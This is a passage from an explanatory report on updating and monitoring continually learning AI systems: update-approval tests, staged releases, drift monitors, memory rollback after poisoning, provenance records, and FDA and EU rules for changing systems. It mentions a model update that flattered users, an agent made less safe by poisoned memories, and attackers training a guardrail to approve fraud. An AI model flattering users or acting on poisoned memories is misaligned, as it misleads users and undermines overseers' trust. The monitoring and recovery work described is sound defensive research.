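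These checks cut the highest false positive rate from 9.8 to 4.5 percent for the drug agent and from 18.3 to 4.4 percent for the launch agent. With the checks, the agents kept 82 and 96 percent, respectively, of the statistical power (the ability to detect real effects) that an ideal selection of safe updates would have given.

An operator can replace an agent's model without a new test if the agent can only choose among fixed procedures and ordinary code computes each result. The operator first tests a rule that approves a case whenever any of the procedures would. No model can approve more wrong cases than this rule does, so that limit still applies when the model changes, as long as the procedures stay the same.

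The guarantee covers only the situations that the researchers simulated. Feng and colleagues, who assumed that evidence comes from real patients, were less optimistic about unlimited updates. They set an error budget for each window of 15 rounds and returned a test's share of the budget once the test fell outside the window. They concluded that permanent error control would give up too many improvements, and suggested that experts review the whole system every couple of years.

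*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that budgets also depend on reasonably stable conditions. In one of Feng's simulations, every proposal was worse than the current version on average, but performance fluctuated over time, so a proposal could look better when tested. Sensitivity ended at 63 percent, whereas keeping the first version would have given 77 percent.

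### Checking results as they arrive

Operators rarely wait for a test to finish before checking the results. If they check a standard test every hour and stop at the first alarming result, each check increases the chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests remain valid no matter how often operators check the results.

Many of these tests work like a bet. Suppose the online shop runs its old and new agents on the same cases and keeps only those that exactly one agent gets wrong. If the new agent is no worse, it should be at fault at most half the time. The shop starts with an imaginary £1 and, for each of these cases, bets a fifth of its current money that the new agent is at fault. Winning a bet multiplies the money by 1.2, and losing multiplies it by 0.8.

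If the new agent is no worse, this bet makes no profit on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the money ever reaches *c* pounds is then at most 1/*c*, so an alarm set at £20 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever sounding when the new agent is no worse. If the new agent is at fault in 24 of 30 such cases, the total is 1.2²⁴ × 0.8⁶, or £20.84, and the alarm sounds. If it is at fault in 15 of 30, only about 54 pence remains.

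People still have to determine which agent was wrong, though an AI judge can reduce the work. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses a judge to choose which cases people should label, then decides whether an update is better, worse or practically unchanged. According to earlier research cited in the paper, using a judge to correct estimates of a model's performance can cut the labelling work by at most half, unless the judge is more accurate than the model under test.

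### Releasing to a few users first

Testing for rare harms requires far larger samples. To show with 95 percent confidence that a harm occurs less than once in 10,000 conversations, an operator needs about 30,000 conversations with no cases, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If one case occurs, the operator needs about 47,000.

A staged release lets operators gather this evidence from real use while limiting the damage. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, a new version causes harm in one in 10,000 of them, and staff take a day to react after the first sign of trouble.

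| Share of users with the new version | Time to reach 30,000 conversations | Harmful conversations during the day staff take to react |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 1 |
| 10% | 7 hours | 10 |
| 100% | 43 minutes | 100 |

The first 30,000 conversations with an update contain three harmful ones on average, whatever share of traffic receives it. A small release reduces the harm that occurs while people work out what went wrong.

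It also takes time. In five hours, 1 percent of this service's users would have about 2,100 conversations, with a 19 percent chance of including even one of the harmful cases. A company that replaces its model every five hours could therefore go through many versions without learning whether any of them causes such a harm. A small operator, such as a shop with 1,000 conversations a day, would need a month to reach 30,000 conversations with all its customers, and about eight years with 1 percent of them. For rare and serious harms, a small operator has to rely mainly on simulated tests and fixed limits, such as a cap on refunds.

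A trial only reveals what the operator measures. When OpenAI tried its flattering GPT-4o update on a small share of users, it measured whether they liked the model, and they did. A trial can also miss delayed harms. For example, a bank may report a fraudulent refund weeks after the trial ends.

If the trial version of an agent writes notes that every other copy reads, customers outside the trial are exposed to its mistakes. The shop should give the trial version its own memory and merge its notes into the shared memory only after checking them.

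### When the right answers come late or not at all

After release, a monitor has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. If a hospital starts treating more young adults, its software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may still work as well as before. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a monitor based on weighted conformal martingales.

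The method measures each prediction's error and ranks it among the errors from an earlier set of cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. As in the shop's test of its agents, the monitor bets that the ranks are not equally likely, and a long run of unusually large errors makes the bet profitable. The weights give more influence to earlier cases that resemble the current patients, so a change in the mix of patients doesn't trigger an alarm by itself.

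A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If both monitors sound an alarm, the system is probably being used on people very unlike those in its data. If only the first monitor does, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as when a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children.

Prinster and colleagues compared this with a method that tracks the error rate directly. Both methods had at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. The table shows the average number of observations each needed to detect a harmful change, over 200 runs.

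| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Direct tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconducting materials | 173 | 803 |

An unweighted martingale was just as fast, so the benefit of the weights was fewer needless alarms. In one test with a harmless change in the population, only the unweighted monitor raised an alarm. The speed advantage shrank when the researchers tolerated occasional false alarms, with delays of 102 and 111 observations on the medical data.

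The false-alarm guarantee assumes that a new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Earlier versions of the paper omitted this assumption. The researchers corrected the theory and say their experiments are unaffected.

The method needs true outcomes, even if they arrive late. If the shop learned the true outcomes of 50 refund claims a week, collecting 173 observations would take three and a half weeks, plus however long the bank took to report each fraud.

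*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) covers a harder case, in which a model keeps adjusting its weights to new inputs and nobody supplies the right answers. The paper's monitor uses the model's uncertainty in place of those answers. It uses 1,000 labelled cases from the original data to find the level of uncertainty that best separates wrong answers from right ones. It recalculates that level after every update, because some adaptation methods make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

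For answers that are simply right or wrong, the basic calculation is

error rate now ≥ share of answers flagged now − share wrongly flagged on the original data

Suppose the monitor wrongly flagged 4 percent of answers on the original data and now flags 22 percent. At least 18 percent of current answers are then wrong. If the original model was wrong 10 percent of the time and the operator tolerates 5 points more, the limit is 15 percent, so the monitor should raise an alarm, subject to a margin for sampling error. The baseline is always the original model's error rate, so slow drift can't change it.

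In tests on heavily corrupted images, the alarm sounded in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method. It did not sound on unchanged images, or on satellite photographs where errors rose but stayed within the limit. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving the same answer to everything. These tests allowed up to a 20 percent chance of a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may still be too long where late detection has serious consequences.

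The calculation assumes that any growth in wrong flags is no larger than the share of errors the monitor misses. This held in nearly all the tests, but nobody can check it without knowing the right answers. A lack of alarms is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If fraudsters teach a guardrail to approve their claims confidently, its uncertainty will not rise. The shop would still need staff to investigate a random sample of approved refunds each week.

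Both monitoring studies tested models that classify things or predict numbers. A language model's free text has no single measure of error, so an operator would first have to choose a narrower question, such as whether a refund was justified.

### Undoing more than the weights

When a monitor finds a harmful change, an operator who kept a copy of the old weights can easily restore them, but this rollback may not solve the problem. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe through its memories alone, so restoring its weights would have made no difference.

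The shop could instead restore the agent's whole memory to an earlier date. If a bad note entered the memory on 1 March and staff found it on 20 March, this would also erase almost three weeks of useful notes and corrected addresses. Deleting only the bad note would keep the rest, but by then the agent may have copied the note into a summary, written a refund tool that follows it and used the resulting conversations as training data.

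In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how often such copies survive by deleting or correcting original records, or changing a tool that stored procedures relied on. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8 and 94.3 percent of the affected items in use. More than 92 percent of the agents' later actions still drew on invalid information.

Their own system, MemoRepair, works in a fixed order:

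1. It finds everything that descends from the bad source and takes it out of use.
2. It tries to rebuild each item from sources that are still valid.
3. It tests the rebuilt items.
4. It returns an item to use only if it passes and every repaired item it depends on has passed too.

No affected item stayed in use, but this follows from the design if the system has a complete record of which items influenced which. After a deletion, MemoRepair restored only 22.4 percent of the items it had a way to repair in one set of tests, and 5.1 percent in the other. Attempting every possible repair raised these figures only to 24.6 and 5.5 percent. An operator who removes bad data can therefore expect to lose much of what the agent built on it.

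Copies of a removed skill can survive in unexpected places. *OBLIVION* (2026), a system for removing an agent's skills, searches six places, including the list of skills, the memory, stored files and old transcripts. In case it misses a copy, it also tracks material derived from the removed skill and checks that material before it can trigger a dangerous action.

Knowing where an item came from helps more than inspecting its contents. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven ways to clean a poisoned memory. The best was to remove every entry from an untrusted source, which scored 0.64, while software that looks for suspicious content scored 0.036. Such software can miss a false business rule that looks ordinary. No automatic method could remove a harmful instruction mixed into a useful entry from a trusted source without destroying the useful part, so a person had to review such entries.

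The October 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues found little evidence on repairing these descendants. Of the 12 groups of benchmarks and defences it compared, two tested rollback in part and none tested it fully. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 435 works on persistent agents. Only 27 offered any way to roll back, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The experiments with MemoRepair and memorywire have begun to provide this evidence, but neither followed an agent that went on learning for months after a repair.

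Chen and colleagues explain that recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack, because one successful route proves an attack, while demonstrating recovery requires ruling out every route by which the bad influence could return. They recommend that operators list which descendants they repaired and which they could not inspect. A rollback cannot recover money that the agent has already paid out.

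### A record that makes reversal possible

Operators can trace descendants reliably only if the system records the links as it creates each item. Four fields would cover most of what the shop needs. Here is a possible record for its agent's note, "Refund damaged goods at once, without a photograph".

| Field | Example | What it lets staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Agent version 41, instructions of 3 March | Restore the earlier state and check what else version 41 wrote |
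| Data source | Conversation 8,812: one customer's claim and five-star rating | Find everything that came from this conversation |
| Approver | Automatic rule that accepts highly rated notes | Correct the rule that let the note in |
| Dependent items | Weekly summary 10, refund tool 3, 212 training examples | Withdraw and repair them together |

The approver field matters because the agent can learn the same lesson again. If the shop deletes the note but still accepts any idea that earns five stars, the agent may write a similar note when it next serves a customer without a camera. Staff should correct that rule before learning resumes, and check a few weeks later whether the note has come back.

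Such a record can be small. To detect outdated items, *MemShift* (2026) stores the number of events in each source, the version of the definition used and the writer. For example, a summary of 12 events needs review once its source contains 13. But a log of everything the agent read is only an approximate list of dependencies, since the agent may have ignored some of it. Staff who withdraw every item on the list will lose some good ones, and any bad item missing from the list will stay in use.

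The record should also refer to customers' conversations instead of copying them. Otherwise the log becomes one more place where private information survives deletion.

### Slower updates and known attacks

Attackers can keep exploiting a flaw while engineers test the fix. Suppose fraudsters find a trick that costs the shop £500 an hour, and a guardrail update that would stop it is ready. The shop can release the update after five hours of tests or after a three-day trial. The trial would take 67 hours longer, in which the shop would lose another £33,500.

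Suppose also that one in 20 such updates has a serious fault that only the longer trial would catch. Waiting is worthwhile on average only if such a fault would cost more than £670,000 (20 × £33,500). The shop should probably release an ordinary guardrail update early, but it should wait if an update might expose every customer's address.

A temporary rule can make waiting much cheaper. If staff immediately send all claims that match the trick for human review, and this stops 80 percent of the losses, the longer trial costs only £6,700. The wait is then justified if a fault would cost at least £134,000. A rule like this is easy to read, affects few customers and takes seconds to remove, so it needs less testing than a change to the guardrail's weights. It should still expire automatically, because fraudsters can provoke such rules to block honest customers.

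By the same reasoning, the shop can remove a permission or block a known trick within minutes, but it should take longer over an update that gives the agent new powers or changes its behaviour everywhere. Fast releases are also more defensible when the shop has practised undoing them.

Undoing an update can bring back old weaknesses. If the shop replaces March's faulty guardrail with January's, fraudsters can again use every trick that the guardrail learned to block between those versions. If staff keep urgent blocks as separate rules, they can restore the old guardrail without losing those blocks, once they have checked that the rules did not cause the fault.

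## What do regulators require of systems that keep changing?

The law requires some products to have an approval or a formal assessment before anyone can use them. An approval applies only to the version that was examined. Requiring a new one for every update would delay improvements, but if updates never required one, the approval would soon be out of date. The United States and the European Union have both settled on a compromise in which the manufacturer describes changes in advance and the first approval covers them.

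### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A 2022 law made an exception for devices with a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again.

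The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, reissued in August 2025, recommends the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It also covers how often they will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every device gets the same update.
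- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the scores that an update must reach.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be selling the device illegally. The 2024 version recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the last modified one. This protects against the gradual decline in performance that Feng and colleagues found when each update only had to match the previous version.

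A plan cannot change what the device is for. The FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running on more smartphones, if their cameras meet the plan's minimum | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving results directly to patients |
| Monitor for intensive care | Fewer false alarms, with detection within an agreed margin of the original | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
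| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better settings for one group of patients at particular hospitals | The same change, checked against a different standard from the one in the plan |

The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on these updates. But a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out. The rules for language models in medicine are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to monitor them after release.

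*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 percent, had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

### Retraining an X-ray classifier

Suppose a manufacturer sells a classifier that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's queue. The authorised version catches 90 percent of misplaced tubes. The manufacturer wants to retrain it as new hospitals supply images from other machines and other patients. Its plan might include these commitments:

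| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain at most twice a year on X-rays from new hospitals, for the same purpose |
| Test data | 1,000 X-rays of misplaced tubes from 20 hospitals whose images never enter training, plus a larger set of correctly placed tubes |
| Acceptance limits | After allowing for sampling error, the update catches at most 2 percentage points fewer misplaced tubes than either the original or the last version; a similar limit applies to false alarms |
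| Withdrawal | Return to the previous version after any month with 31 or more misses per 200 misplaced tubes |

Suppose the retrained classifier catches 40 tubes that the original missed but misses 30 that the original caught, so its score rises from 90 to 91 percent. The 95 percent range for the true difference runs from 0.6 points worse to 2.6 points better, so the update passes this test.

The average can hide a drop in performance at one hospital. If each hospital supplied 50 of the 1,000 X-rays, the classifier could go from catching 45 to catching 35 at one of them and still pass overall. The plan should therefore also set a limit for each hospital, although 50 X-rays give only a rough estimate of performance there.

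Radiologists still read every image after release, so the manufacturer can count what the classifier missed. If its customers see 200 misplaced tubes a month, a classifier that misses 10 percent will miss 20 of them on average. The limit of 31 leaves room for bad luck:

| True miss rate | Chance that a given month triggers withdrawal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 15% | 45% |
| 20% | 96% |

A doubled miss rate would almost certainly trigger withdrawal of the update within a month or two. A rise to 15 percent would take a little over two months on average to trigger withdrawal, and the classifier would miss about ten extra tubes each month until then.

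The FDA's 2024 guidance does not require a rollback trigger. Its appendix only lists rollback among the questions manufacturers should consider. The guidance is stricter about changes to a device's purpose. In one example, a manufacturer retrains a feeding-tube classifier to detect collapsed lungs as well. The new function is equally accurate, but it still needs a new application because the manufacturer's change plan did not mention it.

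A certified parameter region could strengthen a plan like this by guaranteeing a minimum score on old cases whatever the new hospitals' data contained.

### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its main technical requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI in many products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Refund decisions are not on the list, so these requirements probably wouldn't apply to the online shop's agent even if the shop sold to EU customers.

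Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name) may achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after release, the provider must eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

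The X-ray classifier could create such a loop. Radiologists might look only briefly at images it did not flag, overlook some misplaced tubes and record them as correctly placed. Retraining on those records would teach the classifier not to flag similar tubes. The manufacturer could break the loop by having a second radiologist check a random sample without seeing the classifier's result.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3, a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. For example, an unplanned update that only made the classifier faster would not count, but one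 that enabled it to detect collapsed lungs as well would.

Article 43 also exempts changes to a learning system if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's approach but is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe the permitted changes. "Retrain on new hospital data" could cover a small correction or an almost entirely new model. The EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

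A hospital that makes a substantial modification to an AI system may become subject to the provider's obligations, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed them a few days before the first were due to start. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, and Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* give the new dates:

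| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk AI for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Of these rules, only the two bans start in 2026. The Act's earlier bans and its duties for developers of general-purpose models remain in force.

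Slaughter and May also describe an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market, which lasts as long as their design does not change significantly. This spares hospitals from replacing working equipment. It also gives a manufacturer a reason not to redesign an old classifier, even when a redesign would make it safer, because the redesigned system would have to meet the new rules.

### Aircraft and frozen models

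Aviation authorities have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's second concept paper on machine learning (2024) covers only models frozen when the agency approves them and leaves out learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also separates AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in use.

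Engineers can still improve a frozen model by recording data in flight, retraining the model on the ground and submitting the result as a new version. Every aircraft then flies with a tested model, and investigators know which version it used. Updates take longer this way, but the delay matters less for a system that recognises runways than for a guardrail whose attackers change tactics every week.

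Under the 2026 amendment, the EU must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules for AI safety components (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). These include the requirement on feedback loops. Aviation still keeps its own authorities and approval procedures.

### When is a frontier model a new model?

US state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

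If a developer judges each update only against the one before, a long series of small changes may never trigger a report. Comparing each update with the last reported version would prevent this.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require published frameworks, as well as reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so.

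A yearly audit is poorly suited to a product that changes several times a day. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, an auditor who examined one version thoroughly would cover only one of about 1,750 that year. An audit of the release process would cover more. Suppose the company skipped a required safety test on 5 percent of its updates. An auditor who checked the records of 60 randomly chosen updates would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one skipped test. If the company skipped the test only once that year, the chance would be about 3 percent.

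Records also don't show which important tests nobody thought to require. The OpenAI update that made its model flatter users did well in the company's formal checks, but none of them measured sycophancy, so an auditor would have needed to ask which tests were missing.

### Improvement or unseen drift?

Supporters of change plans argue that freezing a device also carries risks. Patients remain exposed to the old version's mistakes while a better one waits for approval, and the old version may suit today's patients less well than it suited the original ones. Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity".

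A real example is Fibresolve, which analyses lung scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the version the FDA authorised with a second version developed under a change plan. The first version used only scans, and the second added a new type of model that also considers age, sex and lung capacity. If no lung capacity measurement is available, the software uses the first version.

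The researchers, who include staff of the manufacturer, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom the software cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The second version was right about six more patients, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study gives good evidence that the update did no great harm, which was the plan's main test, but it does not measure how much time the plan saved.

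The same study shows how a plan could allow some drift. Its plan permitted the new version to be up to 10 percentage points worse than the original, after accounting for sampling error. The estimated gain in detection was 3.6 points, with a 95 percent range from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. With similar uncertainty, a version that missed four more patients than the original could have stayed within the margin, though it might still have failed the plan's other test, which required the update to meet the original device's minimum standards.

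Comparing each update with the original at least keeps it from losing another 10 points every time. But data from the same 300 patients had already supported the first authorisation, and in its guidance the FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep repeated use of test data from biasing the results.

The device used for comparison can also change. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called the predicate. The FDA requires manufacturers to compare a new device with the predicate as it was before any changes under the predicate's plan. But once the agency clears the changed version in a later application, that version can also serve as a predicate. The agency does not intend to re-review changes that followed the plan, though it still looks at the device's current performance. Small accepted losses could then add up across applications,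 as in bio-creep.

Dabek and colleagues found 43 plans and checked whether four elements of each were public: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates. All four were public for 72 percent of the plans. For the rest, a hospital or other outsider could not fully check what the manufacturer had permission to change.

Nobody has yet shown whether devices with plans harm more or fewer patients than other devices. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 of which (6.3 percent) had been recalled at least once. At that rate, two or three of the 43 devices with plans would be recalled, too few to reveal a difference. Regulators could learn more by requiring manufacturers to publish each version's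 score beside the original's, using data from patients new to both versions.
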